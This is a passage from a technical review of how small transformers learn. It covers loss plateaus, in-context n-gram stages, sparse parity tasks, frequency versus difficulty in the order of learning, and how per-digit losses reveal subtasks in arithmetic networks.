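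In the prefix-sum task, where consecutive correct outputs are never equal, the network showed another form of repetition. It didn't learn to repeat tokens back to back, but it used only a few different tokens in each answer, and the similarity of its hidden states still reached 0.8. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to write the first number 16 times, so that repetition was the correct answer, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

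While the loss was flat, the network was learning which input numbers to attend to. Each sum requires attention to two of them, and Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention on the right positions. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share rose noticeably and the outputs became less repetitive.

One experiment tested whether attention was holding the network back by multiplying the attention scores at the right positions by a constant, starting from a chosen training step. With a factor of 10 from the beginning, the network learned the task sooner, and similarity peaked briefly at about 0.6. When the multiplication started later, at step 25, 50 or 75, similarity dropped immediately and the network then converged. Factors of 0.2 and 0.5 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

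In another experiment, Gopalani and Hu copied the embeddings and attention weights from a trained network into a new one, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random starting values. The new network learned much faster, and its loss had no significant plateau. This was true even when they supplied only the attention weights that determine which positions the network attends to. When they supplied a trained MLP or trained embeddings instead, the plateau remained.

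These interventions are good evidence that learning where to attend takes up most of the plateau in this task. They don't explain why this learning is slow, which Gopalani and Hu leave as an open question. Part of the reason may be that attending to the right positions improves the predictions very little until the network can also add the numbers there, since a single summand gives a gain of only 0.06 nats. In copying, attention to the right position gives the answer directly, and the plateau is short.

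The plateau also appeared in more complex networks, so it was not an artifact of the simple one used in the main experiments. That network was a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Its attention was linear, meaning that it lacked the softmax function that normally turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. Gopalani and Hu chose linear attention because earlier research had suggested that vanishing gradients in softmax cause sudden learning. The plateau was longer with softmax. They also found one in networks with up to six layers or with several heads, and with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of the Adam optimizer.

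They then looked for the same symptoms in early pretraining checkpoints of language models. They had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generate eight tokens for each of 100 science questions. The average similarity of the last-layer states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers consisted of one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2 7B, similarity was 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at step 600. So the repetition and the parallel states do occur in large models, but the measurements don't show that these models were at a plateau or had a partial solution.

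### Plateaus at sub-n-gram solutions

The link between plateaus and partial solutions has a mathematical basis for in-context n-gram tasks. In an n-gram sequence, the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous n − 1 tokens. In the in-context version, each training sequence has its own randomly drawn table of probabilities, so the network has to estimate the table from that sequence. To predict the next token in a trigram sequence (n = 3), the network should find earlier places where the two most recent tokens appeared in the same order, one right after the other, and count which tokens followed them.

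Cruder estimators, called sub-n-gram solutions, use less of the history. A bigram estimator matches only the last token, and a unigram estimator counts how often each token has occurred so far. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) calculated the losses of the estimators up to n = 4 and trained a network on 4-gram sequences. The plateaus in its test loss matched the calculated values.

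They also proved that the gradient is almost zero at parameter settings that implement these estimators. Suppose that B follows A with probability 0.9 if the token before A was C and 0.1 if it was D, and that both cases are equally common. A bigram estimator can't distinguish the two cases, so it predicts 0.5 after every A, which is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. A small parameter change that shifts both predictions equally lowers the loss in one case as much as it raises it in the other, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

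Only a change that makes the prediction depend on the earlier token would lower the loss. In the constructed networks, the attention heads that could fetch this token output zero, and the next layer doesn't use their output. A small change to either the heads or the next layer has no effect unless the other changes too. The network therefore receives almost no signal to start using the earlier token, much as in the saddle-to-saddle account of training.

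The theorem concerns a simplified two-layer transformer, in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention scores. It establishes that training would be slow at these points, but not that training reaches them or how long it stays. The evidence that training reaches them comes from experiments with short sequences. Varre and colleagues trained the simplified transformer on trigram sequences of 32 tokens with five different symbols and inspected its two first-layer heads at each plateau. At first both heads spread their attention over all earlier tokens. Later both attended to the previous token, which made the network a bigram estimator. Finally one head shifted to the token before that, which made the network a trigram estimator.

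The loss alone might not have been enough to identify the middle stage. In these data the last token is, on average, no more informative than the one before it. An estimator that matched only the second-to-last token should therefore have about the same loss as a bigram estimator, and Varre and colleagues show that it can be a stationary point too. The attention maps established which token the network was using.

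### Different solutions at the same height

The average loss on the tens digit is ambiguous in the same way. Base Add without the carry gives an average of 0.69 nats, but so does a network that puts all its probability on the right digit for 70% of questions and spreads it evenly over the ten digits for the other 30%. The losses on individual questions would distinguish the two. With Base Add, each loss is 0.60 nats if there is no carry and 0.80 if there is one, while in the other network each is either 0 or 2.30.

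A more thorough check compares the network's predictions with those of each candidate on the same inputs, since two predictors with the same average loss can make very different predictions. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) does this for sequences in which each token depends on the previous 12, in three groups of four, with more recent groups having more influence. The candidates are the best predictors using one group, two groups or all three. The paper measures how far the network is from each with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two sets of probabilities are identical. The network first approached the one-group predictor, then moved away from it toward the two-group predictor, and ended near the full solution.

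Yüksel and colleagues also found that a candidate on the list may never appear as a stage. When the three groups had equal influence, the network learned one of them first and then the other two together, skipping the two-group stage. When their influence differed slightly, the stages overlapped.

When loss is averaged over tokens, it can plateau at levels that don't occur in the loss for any single token. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 16 random bits followed by 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The average loss fell in jumps separated by plateaus. They plotted the loss for each output bit separately and found that a jump occurred when the network learned one of the 16 parities.

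As with any sparse parity, the loss on each output bit stays flat, here at 0.69 nats, until the network has identified all the relevant input bits. Learning one parity lowers the average loss over the 32 tokens by about 0.02 nats, so a plateau halfway down shows only that the network has learned eight parities, not which eight. There are 12,870 possible sets, and Baherwani and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned the parities in different orders.

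Researchers can also list the wrong candidates. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) uses a game in which potions change the properties of stones. Each round uses eight of the 108 possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and a potion changes a stone into one that shares an edge with it. The network sees examples for two of the three pairs of opposite potions and has to work out what the third pair does. The examples connect the stones into two separate groups of four, and the answer is always in the group that doesn't contain the starting stone.

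The network first narrowed the answer from 108 stones to eight. Saha and colleagues split accuracy into steps and found that it next learned to pick the right stone within the correct group of four, while still choosing that group only about half the time. It learned to choose the group last. The more obvious order would be to learn the group before the stone, narrowing the candidates from 108 to eight, then four, then one, with reference losses of 4.68, 2.08, 1.39 and 0 nats.

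Another property of the stones, their reward value, explains this. Stones one potion apart have neighboring values in a fixed order, so the network could use the values to pick out likely neighbors of the starting stone without knowing how the two groups fit together. Two of a stone's three neighbors are in its own group, which is the wrong one, and the network's choice of group did get worse for a while as it learned this rule. Hiding all the reward values from the trained network cut its accuracy to below 10%. This confirms that the network needs them, although such a drastic change to the input could also disrupt it in other ways.

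### Long plateaus and slow optimization

The length of a plateau is a poor guide to how complicated the missing subtask is. Baherwani and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of colored cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. They gave a four-layer transformer successive states of a row, from which it had to infer which of 256 rules was in use. With four colors, guessing gave a loss of ln 4 = 1.39 nats. They measured how many training steps the network took to get below 1.3.

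Widening the row doesn't change the rule or the loss from guessing, but the network has to find the three cells that matter among more cells. The plateau grew in proportion to this search, and each increase in width multiplied its length. At a width of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention scores toward the relevant cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every width. Adding rules or colors, or applying the rule several times between one state and the next, did not lengthen the plateau.

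Yüksel and colleagues found that a network learned more slowly when the random starting weights of its attention heads differed less. When the heads started out identical, they stayed identical and the network learned the pattern for only one of the three groups of tokens, but slight differences were enough for it to learn all three.

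## How difficulty and frequency set the order of learning in parity experiments

Networks trained on addition often fail on long carry chains. These chains are rare in random sums and also take more steps to work out, so either property could explain the failure. In parity tasks, researchers can vary the two separately, making a parity harder by having it depend on more bits, or rarer by including fewer training questions about it. They also choose which bits count, so they know every part of the answer in advance. Success is easy to detect because a network that has found only some of the bits does no better than guessing.

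### Hidden progress on a single parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of network on one sparse parity at a time. The loss stayed near the level of random guessing for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but the weights made steady progress while the loss was flat. Barak and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the networks were searching blindly, which could produce the same loss curve. In a blind search, the weights would change at random until they happened upon the right bits, without getting any closer beforehand.

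Their measure was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, and it rose during the plateau. Weights on the relevant bits have slightly larger gradients than the others, and training amplifies the difference. The largest change reflects the few weights that are growing, while an average over all weights would mostly reflect the irrelevant ones, which make up 97% of the input weights when three bits out of 100 matter.

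A rise in this measure doesn't identify the function the network is starting to compute. To connect the rise with the parity, researchers have to check that the weights that moved furthest belong to the relevant bits.

### Hundreds of parities at different frequencies

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the task to a dataset containing many parities, which they call multitask sparse parity. In their main experiment, each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it determines which of 500 parities the network has to compute. Each parity depends on three of the task bits, so all are about equally hard, but their frequencies differ widely. The i-th most common parity appears with probability proportional to i^(−1.4). In a batch of 20,000 examples, about 6,900 involve the most common parity and only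 about one involves the rarest.

A network with one hidden layer learned the parities at different times, roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each parity stayed flat and then fell steeply, while the average loss over all of them declined smoothly. Someone who saw only the average could not tell that the network was learning the parities separately.

Michaud and colleagues propose that this also happens in large language models. In their quantization model, prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a network either has or lacks. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and how often predictions need each one follows a power law. Suppose the k-th quantum has a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)) and each quantum lowers the loss equally on the examples that need it. After a network has learned the first n quanta, the loss it can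 still remove is proportional to the total frequency of the rest, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). With α = 0.4, as in the parity experiment, halving this loss takes about 5.7 times as many quanta.

The researchers expected the training time for a parity to be inversely proportional to its frequency. They counted a parity as learned when its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that the time scaled as the frequency to the power −0.81. A parity ten times rarer therefore took about 6.5 times as long to learn, instead of ten times. The average loss also fell faster than expected, in proportion to the number of steps to the power −0.45 instead of −0.29. The shorter learning times explain only part of this gap, because an exponent of −0.81 for the individual parities would give −0.35 for the average. The rest may come from the limited number of parities, since the remaining loss drops to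 zero once the network has learned all 500.

### Why a rare task may wait for a common one

Frequency can have a much weaker effect when there are two tasks. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on two independent parities, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare parity took only about twice as long to learn, and the network began making rapid progress on it once it had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

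The delay in learning the rarer task has been attributed to the optimizer. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients of the two tasks, and if the tasks depend on different directions in parameter space, neither slows the other. Sign gradient descent instead moves every parameter by the same fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The common task has the larger gradient and determines nearly all the signs, so the rare task makes little progress until the common one is almost finished. The parity experiment used Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients and so behaves partly like sign descent.

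Liu and colleagues tested this in a simplified model that contains no parities. Each task is a direction in a space of 1,000 parameters, and skill at the task rises from 0 to 1 as the parameters move in that direction. With plain gradient descent, the time needed to learn the rare task was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. With sign descent, that time leveled off at twice the time needed for the common task as the rare task became rarer. Adam's learning time fell between the two.

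An even simpler model treats each training step as a limited resource that the tasks share. Let uᵢ be the part of task i that the network has still to learn, pᵢ the task's frequency and η the overall speed of learning. For two tasks,

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + N₀),

where N₀ stands for the resources lost to noise. If N₀ is zero, the two rates add up to −η. The total skill then grows at a constant speed, so learning both tasks takes twice as long as learning one alone. The equations also give u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁), which shows how cleanly one task follows the other. If the second task is ten times rarer, the network has already learned 37% of it when it has learned 99% of the first. If it is a hundred times rarer, the figure is below 5%. This agrees with simulations of the 1,000-parameter model with up to ten tasks, in which a clear domino sequence appeared only when frequencies fell steeply,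 and then only for the first few tasks.

The same idea helps to explain why rarity mattered more in the experiment with 500 parities. If a network learned tasks one after another and spent equal time on each, the time at which it finished a task would be proportional to the task's place in the order. With two tasks, it would finish the second after twice as long as the first, however rare the second was. Among the 500 parities, one that is ten times rarer than another is about 5.2 times as far down the order. The observed factor of 6.5 in learning time is between 5.2 and the factor of ten expected if time were inversely proportional to frequency.

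The simplified models explain only how one task can delay learning of another, not why learning a single parity involves a plateau. In these models, a task's gradient is largest at the start and shrinks as the skill improves, whereas the gradient for a parity starts out tiny.

Liu and colleagues also observed a domino effect when one task depended on another. Competition between unrelated tasks can produce the same sequence, so two drops in quick succession don't show that the later task uses the result of the earlier one.

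### Composite parities that need their parts

Researchers can test such a dependence by removing the easier task from the training data. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) did this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using compositional multitask sparse parity. Each of four control bits corresponds to a different group of four of the 64 task bits. In an atomic sample, one control bit is on and the answer is the parity of its four task bits. In a composite sample, all four control bits are on and the answer is the parity of all 16 corresponding task bits.

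They trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal shares of the four atomic tasks and the composite task. The networks learned the atomic tasks first, and 27 then learned the composite task within two billion samples, most of them in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks received only composite samples, and none learned the task within two billion. By that limit, they had seen about five times as many composite samples as the first group, because only a fifth of the mixed data was composite.

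The atomic samples made the composite task easier to learn. Frequency can't explain this result, because the composite task was more frequent in the runs that failed. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer learns the four small parities and the second combines them, and that combining them is no harder than learning a four-bit parity.

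This is probably not the whole explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer have no later layer to combine the small parities, yet 19 of 40 learned the composite task from the mixed data, although more slowly. The atomic samples may also help by strengthening the weights on the 16 relevant bits, which would leave the network fewer bits to search. Michaud and colleagues did not separate these effects. They also call the task fairly contrived, and the atomic samples might matter less in a task that combines its parts with a function other than XOR.

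### Demand and conditional complexity

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) combine frequency and difficulty in one formula. They adopt the term quantum for a reusable computation that a network acquires suddenly. The demand for a quantum, p, is the probability that a random training example requires it. When the task is to add numbers with random digits, every column requires Base Add, so the demand for it is 1 for a typical column. The rule for passing a carry along matters only when the column's digits sum to nine, so the demand for it is about 0.1.

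To derive the time it takes to acquire a quantum, Minniti and colleagues assume that building it means moving the parameters in some direction. On the examples that need the quantum, the gradient pushes the parameters in that direction with average strength s. The other examples are assumed to contribute nothing on average. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the parameters a distance ηps. If they have to move a distance d before the quantum works reliably, the number of steps is

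T = d / (ηps) = κ / (ηp), where κ = d/s.

They call κ the conditional complexity. It is large if the network is far from a solution or if the gradient pushes it only weakly toward one. It is conditional because it depends on what the network can already compute. Their example is x⁸, which may be hard to learn directly but is easier for a network that has learned to square a number and can repeat the operation.

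The formula implies that the network next learns the quantum with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity, κ. A quantum with κ = 10 that is needed in half of all examples takes twice as long to learn as one with κ = 1 that is needed in a tenth of them, so the network learns the rarer one first. Learning it may then lower the κ of other quanta and change the order in which they are learned.

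The derivation treats s as constant while the network learns a quantum. But for a parity, the gradient grows as the relevant weights grow, so κ can only summarize the whole process. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that sign descent and Adam weaken the effect of demand. Any observed learning time implies some value of κ, so the formula is easy to fit after the fact. Testing it requires measuring κ separately or holding it fixed while demand changes.

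### Hierarchical sparse parity

Minniti and colleagues ran such tests on a task they call hierarchical sparse parity. The tasks form trees, and each task has its own small set of bits, usually two. A root task's answer is the parity of its bits. Every other task's answer is the NAND of its parent's answer and the parity of its own bits. Suppose a root's bits are 1 and 0, so its answer is 1. If its child's bits are also 1 and 0, their parity is 1, and the child's answer is the NAND of 1 and 1, which is 0. The network receives the full bit string, an arbitrary label for the task and the correct answer. It isn't given the tree, the positions of the relevant bits or any intermediate result, so it could compute the answer in another way.

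In the simplest version, all 64 tasks are roots. Each is the parity of two bits, so they are roughly equal in complexity. Their frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The rank correlation between a task's frequency and the step at which the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the tasks in exact order of frequency, starting with the most frequent. The correlation was −0.77 and −0.71 with new starting weights, and −0.71 and −0.63 with frequencies assigned to different tasks. Frequency has a strong effect on the order but doesn't fully determine it, even when every parity has two bits. Minniti and colleagues think the timing also depends on how easily the network optimizes each task and on bits that several tasks share.

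The loss curves for individual tasks were steep, but their average was smooth, as in multitask sparse parity. Minniti and colleagues found that the transition in the average loss was 22.6 times broader than the median task's.

### A pause at half a bit

In another experiment, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of one private bit and a three-bit parity shared with seven other tasks. On one task examined closely, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed near half a bit, the loss expected from knowing only one input of a NAND, and fell again when the network learned the shared parity at around step 12,000.

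The network learned the shared parity much later than the private bit, even though more tasks needed the parity. If the 32 tasks were equally common, demand for the parity was eight times as high, yet it took about 16 times as long to learn. By the formula, its conditional complexity would then be more than 100 times as high. This is plausible, since theory suggests that, with the 96 bits in this experiment, the gradient is about a hundred times weaker for three relevant bits than for one. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the figures come from one task in a single training run.

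As Minniti and colleagues point out, the half-bit level also doesn't show that the network represents the two parts separately.

### When the child comes before the parent

To weigh demand against complexity, Minniti and colleagues used two-level trees and varied how often questions about children and parents appeared in the training data. Across three runs, there were 96 child-parent pairs. When questions about a child were 1.1 times as common as questions about its parent, the network learned the parent first in every pair. It learned the child first in seven pairs when questions about the child were twice as common, and in 73 pairs when they were five times as common.

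The tasks were the same in all three conditions, so frequency alone changed the order. According to the formula, a child comes first when its extra demand outweighs the extra complexity of learning it without the parent. The order changed mostly between ratios of two and five, so if we count only direct questions as demand, learning a typical child directly was between two and five times as complex as learning its parent.

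That difference is small compared with the one for composite parities, which networks failed to learn at all without their parts. NAND probably explains much of this, since the loss on questions about the child falls as soon as the network has learned one of the two parities.

Minniti and colleagues also tested whether the children depended on the parents by reconstructing the loss curve in two ways. The first counted a task as solved once the network had learned it, and the second only once the network had learned the task's parent too. At a ratio of five, the average error was 0.070 bits for the first and 0.136 bits for the second, which suggests that many children did not depend on a parent the network had already learned. At a ratio of 1.1, the two reconstructions were identical. They would be identical whenever the network learns parents before children, so this result does not establish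 that the network used the parents' answers to compute the children's.

A deeper hierarchy with 60 tasks gave similar evidence. Learning time was nearly inversely proportional to frequency, so a task ten times rarer took about 9.6 times as long. Each further level in the tree added only about 14% to the time, and Minniti and colleagues conclude that a task's ancestors were not strict prerequisites.

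They also used the hierarchy to predict how the average loss should fall with network size. They adjusted the frequencies to create three cases with predicted exponents of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.34, and measured 0.20, 0.26 and 0.32. Their prediction of how loss falls with more training data was less reliable. In one case, the predicted exponent was 0.17, but the measured exponent was 0.19 over the earlier half of the fitted curve and 0.11 over the later half. Even a good fit would be weak evidence about the order in which a network learns, because different mechanisms can produce the same power law.

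### Learning to name numbers

In parity experiments, the researchers know the parts of the task before training. Minniti and colleagues also tried to discover the parts from the training process, using a task in which a transformer writes numbers as English words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They trained a small three-layer transformer on 300 numbers with up to six digits.

For every word the network had to predict, the researchers estimated how much each update to a layer lowered the loss on that word. They did this by comparing the gradient for that word with the gradient for all the training data. If the two point in a similar direction, an update that helps the data as a whole also helps with that word. They then looked for groups of predictions that improved at the same times. Each group has a list marking whether each prediction belongs to it and a curve showing when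 its predictions improved.

This produced 13 candidate quanta. Three made nearly all their progress in the first interval between saved checkpoints, and the others improved in separate bands between about steps 250 and 1,500. Candidates that applied to fewer predictions tended to appear later, as the formula predicts. Minniti and colleagues estimated each candidate's complexity by counting the groups of MLP weights involved in its updates. In three versions of the analysis, the rank correlation between acquisition time and the ratio of demand to complexity was between −0.74 and −0.78. All three versions used the same training run, and the complexity measure only roughly approximates κ, so this is more a consistency check than an independent test.

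A second model, built from the 13 candidates, had about a third as many parameters as the transformer. It predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time when both received the correct earlier words. When they had to write whole number names, the transformer got 70.3% right and the second model got 45.7%. The candidates therefore capture much of the transformer's behavior on single words, but they leave out enough for errors to build up over a whole answer.

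The analysis also pointed to a weakness. No part of the second model responded reliably to zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made many of its errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues wrote a program for naming numbers, divided it into 20 quanta and trained a network with this structure. They then trained an ordinary ten-layer transformer to match that network's intermediate outputs as well as to predict the words. Its accuracy on whole number names improved:

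| Test numbers | Ordinary training | With intermediate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set of up to six digits | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Numbers with zeros between other digits | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Numbers of at least 1,000 whose last three digits form a number from 1 to 99 | 50.5% | 89.9% |

The targets are absent after training, so the improvement is in the transformer itself. However, the comparison used only one random seed and had no control with shuffled targets. That control would help show whether the gain comes from this particular division into subtasks or just from having additional targets.

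### Whether acquisition is all or nothing

The parity experiments give good evidence that a network can learn each of many computations suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. They are weaker evidence that computations in general are either fully learned or not learned at all, because the researchers chose a task in which sharp drops were likely. Michaud and colleagues present multitask sparse parity as a proof of concept that the quantization model works for data with the right structure.

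Even for parity, the change is sudden mainly in the loss. Barak and colleagues found that the weights change gradually before the loss drops. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simplified model of multitask sparse parity based on two-layer linear networks. In this model, a skill's strength grows at a rate proportional to both its current strength and the amount still missing, which gives a continuous S-shaped curve. A skill that starts at 0.001 of its final strength takes about half as long to reach 0.1 as it does to reach 0.9. On a long time axis, the curve looks like a step, although the skill grows throughout.

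Researchers therefore need a threshold to decide when a network has acquired a skill. For most of their parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues require a score above 0.8 in five evaluations in a row. The choice of measure can affect the order in which skills seem to be learned. In the run that paused at half a bit, the network first answered every test question for the highlighted task correctly at step 11,400, but the shared parity, which the task supposedly requires, didn't pass its 80% threshold until step 12,550.

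The evidence for discrete quanta is less direct in language models. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on many quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little. This may be right, but enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve, so researchers can test the explanation only by identifying the quanta independently of the loss curve.

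Part of the discreteness in the number-naming study comes from its method, which treats each prediction as either belonging to a candidate quantum or not, and doesn't allow negative contributions. Under these restrictions, the 13 candidates accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in the estimated improvements, depending on the layer, while 13 unrestricted patterns accounted for 75% to 79%. Some of the gap comes from ruling out negative contributions, since in about a fifth of the estimated effects, an update made a prediction worse. The method doesn't require a candidate's progress to be sudden, so the separate bands of improvement are some evidence for stages in learning. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that more complex skills may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

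## Loss by digit and by subtask in arithmetic experiments

In the parity experiments, each question belongs to one task, so researchers can plot a loss curve for each task. But an arithmetic question such as 457 + 368 involves several subtasks at once. To get separate curves, researchers split the loss by output digit, question type, or both.

Separate loss curves can reveal failures that the average hides. If a network has a loss of 5 nats on one question in 200 and zero on the rest, its average loss is only 0.025 nats, but a separate curve for the rare questions would show the full 5 nats.

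### Carrying lags behind adding

Quirke and Barez split the loss by digit and by subtask for a one-layer transformer with three attention heads. The model adds two five-digit numbers and writes the six digits of the answer, starting with the most significant. Besides Base Add, Make Carry and Use Carry, they define two subtasks for columns that sum to nine. Make Sum 9 detects such a column, and Use Sum 9 passes a carry through it.

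The six digits had clearly different loss curves, which suggested that the network learned a partly separate calculation for each. The loss fell fastest on the first digit, which is easier to guess than the others because it is always 0 or 1. The units digit, which needs only Base Add, soon had the smoothest curve once its loss began to fall.

Quirke and Barez then sorted the questions for each digit into those that need only Base Add, those that also need Use Carry, and those that need Use Sum 9. On the middle digits, the loss curves for the first two groups started equally high, dropped steeply with Base Add ahead, and then declined slowly together. They concluded that the network refines the two subtasks separately. They also suggested that the three phases correspond to memorization, discovery of the algorithm, and cleanup, but "memorization" describes the first phase poorly because the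 network received fresh examples at every step.

Some of this lag would appear even if the network could not detect carries. As calculated earlier, a network that has learned only Base Add and the frequency of carries has a loss of 0.60 nats on questions without an incoming carry and 0.80 on questions with one. The two curves therefore separate as soon as the network learns Base Add, so a gap between them is weak evidence for a separate carrying mechanism.

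The curve for Use Sum 9 was much noisier. The network did well on simple cases such as 45 + 55 = 100 but had a high loss on cascades such as 445 + 555 = 1000, where a carry has to pass through two or more columns. Quirke and Barez explain the high loss by the number of columns the network reads. When the network writes the thousands digit, one head adds the digits of the thousands column, another determines whether the hundreds column sums to less than nine, exactly nine or more than nine, and a third determines whether the tens column produces a carry. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens columns both sum to nine, and the carry comes from the units column, which none of the heads reads at that point.

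Cascades are rare in random sums, so Quirke and Barez added more of them to the training data, but the network still failed on them. Even splitting the loss by subtask can obscure this failure. In their table of final losses, Use Sum 9 has the lowest loss of the three groups, below 0.001. They warn that these values are not very informative because the groups differ so much in size.

The inferred algorithm was checked with ablations. Overwriting everything the network had computed before the equals sign made no difference, so the calculation starts at the equals sign. Removing the output of the attention heads at each of the next six positions mainly damaged the answer digit the network was about to write. Removing one particular head raised the loss on Base Add questions from below 0.1 to about 4 (3.7 in the main text, 4.7 in an appendix). Guessing uniformly among the ten digits would give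 a loss of 2.30 nats, so the damaged network was confidently wrong. Removing either of the other two heads had little effect on these questions.

These results support the claim that Base Add depends mostly on one head. The experiments don't test the last step of the proposed algorithm, in which the MLP looks up the answer digit in a memorized table. The table would need 60 entries, one for each combination of two possible states of the farthest column, three of the next and ten possible sums. Quirke and Barez say they have not proven this step experimentally. A second network they trained with a different random seed and optimizer had similar attention patterns and the same weakness on cascades.

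### Time lags in multiplication

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, applied this approach to a one-layer transformer that multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. They define these subtasks:

- Base Multiply finds the product of two digits.
- Carry works out what the column to the right passes on.
- Use Carry adds this to the product in the current column.
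- Use Carry and Further Carry does the same in a column that then passes on a carry of its own.

The hundreds column of 47134 × 9 = 424206 shows why the last subtask is harder. 1 × 9 produces no carry by itself, but adding the 3 carried from the tens column makes 12. The network therefore can't compute whether the hundreds column produces a carry without the carry from the tens column.

The loss fell first on Base Multiply questions without a carry. The losses for Carry and for Base Multiply with a carry fell next, at about the same time. The loss for Use Carry stayed flat until the network had learned Carry, and the loss for Use Carry and Further Carry fell last and was the noisiest. This order matches the dependencies between the subtasks, but the early fall on questions without a carry may partly reflect how easy some of them are. Of the 100 combinations of two digits, 42 have a product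 below ten, and in 20 of these the multiplier is 0 or 1, so the network only has to write 0 or copy a digit.

Splitting the loss by digit showed that the model first learned the units digit, which receives no carry, and the highest digit, which is only a carry. It learned the four digits between them later, at similar times.

As in the addition network, the three attention heads attended to three neighboring digits at a time, so this network could not handle long chains of carries. Qiu and colleagues therefore had the network write the answer in reverse, starting with the units digit, so it could use the digits it had already written. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 99.3%, and one head now attended mainly to the earlier answer digits.

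The one-layer network got no products of two five-digit numbers right, with the digits in either ordinary or reversed order. With the ordinary order, it always got the units digit right and got the highest digit right 91% of the time, but its accuracy on most of the middle digits was about chance. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues set some of the multiplier's digits to zero. When only the multiplier's first and last digits could vary, accuracy was 40% and 29% on the two answer digits where the partial products overlap most, and above 95% on most other digits. They concluded that the network had difficulty holding and adding several intermediate results.

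They then tried combining reversal with more layers and with a larger share of simple training examples, in which only one digit of the multiplier can differ from zero:

| Change to training on five-digit products | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Reversed answers | 0.0% |
| More simple examples | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and more simple examples | 64.9% |
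| All three | 99.9% |

The diagnosis was useful, since a network with all three changes solved the task. Its success doesn't confirm that it uses the subtasks in the list, because easier examples and more layers could help with many procedures. The share of simple examples needed tuning, and too many reduced accuracy.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the study to addition, division and written intermediate steps. A one-layer network that wrote out the partial products reached 80.2% on five-digit multiplication, and 99.6% when it also reversed the answer. The paper attributes 79.1% to greater depth alone, compared with 1.6% in the earlier table. However, 79.1% matches the earlier paper's twelve-layer run, which appears to have included extra simple examples, so some of the gain probably comes from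 the data.

The later paper also provides more direct evidence that different heads handle different subtasks. Qiu and colleagues replaced the output of one head at a time with its average. Three subtasks each depended heavily on a different head. Replacing that head's output raised the loss on the subtask's questions from almost zero to between 5.6 and 7.8, while replacing any other head's output raised it to at most 1.3.

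Their division results show that a digit's loss can fall without the network learning the procedure for computing that digit. When dividing by a single digit, the network learned the quotient's digits roughly from highest to lowest, as in long division, but it learned the units digit early. Qiu and colleagues explain that the network can guess this digit. If the dividend ends in 4, the divisor is 6 and there is no remainder, the quotient must end in 4 or 9. With longer divisors, a one-layer network got the units digit right 90.5% of the time and the tens digit only 10.5%. It got the earlier steps of long division wrong, so it could not have used them to find the units digit.

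### Learning sums from the highest digit down

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The network learned the thousands digit first, followed by the hundreds, tens and units, even though the units digit is the easiest to work out by the school method.

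When Zhao and colleagues reversed the answers, the network had to write the units digit first but still learned it last, so the order in which it writes the digits doesn't explain the pattern. With reversed answers, the network also took longer to learn the task, and its errors dropped more abruptly. The pattern held for other random seeds, two scrambled orders of the answer digits and reversed digits within the input numbers. It also held for networks of 20 and 100 million parameters, and for Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on the same sums.

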